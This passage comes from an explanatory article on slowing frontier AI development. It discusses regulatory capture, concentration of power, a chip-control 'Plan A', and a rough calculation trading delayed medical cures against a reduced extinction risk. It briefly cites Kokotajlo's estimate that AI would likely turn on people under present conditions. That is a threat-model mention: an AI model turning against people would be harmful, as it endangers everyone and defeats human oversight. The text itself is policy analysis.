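Slowing AI development requires someone to decide who may continue and who must wait, and they could abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticised Amodei's plan on related grounds, complaining that Amodei said a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks large companies would help write the rules and use them to keep out competitors.

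Some rules are more likely than others to favour large companies. A company with thousands of employees can afford expensive audits more easily than one with 20. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier has the opposite effect, because the leader has to wait while its rivals catch up. A government could also exempt small companies until their models became powerful enough to matter.

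An unrestrained race could concentrate power even more, because a company whose research accelerated by itself would keep pulling further ahead. Plan A tries to prevent this by holding AI development at one level long enough for companies in several countries to reach it. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity, with many similar products and public information about the values each is trained to follow.

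If many companies have nearly superhuman AI, no single one can easily dominate, but more of them could break the agreement. Publishing research makes breaking it easier, because a company that left would already know how its rivals' models worked. Plan A therefore depends more on controlling chips than a slowdown with only two or three companies would.

### What would delay cost?

Slower AI could also delay medical treatments that would save lives. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, so the harm from such a delay is real to him.

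We can roughly compare the lives lost by slowing AI with the lives it might save. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually allow medicine to prevent a third of those deaths, and slowing AI by a year would delay all of these treatments by a year, the delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, reducing the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.25 percentage points would save the same number on average. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the chance by 2.5 points to save as many lives as it lost.

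On these assumptions, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a year's delay, without counting future generations. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI would turn on people under present conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A. If he is right, a ten-year delay is easily worthwhile. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly and remain manageable, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, may think that pacing would reduce the risk by less than 0.25 percentage points. So the decision depends much more on how much danger one expects than on exactly how many lives new treatments could save.

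The calculation probably overstates the harm of a slowdown, because slowing frontier AI development needn't stop medical research. Scientists could keep using existing models, and new drugs would still have to go through trials that AI can't shorten much. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved beyond its level in mid-2026, it would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. The harm would be much greater if a government restricted all uses of AI instead of the research that makes it more powerful.
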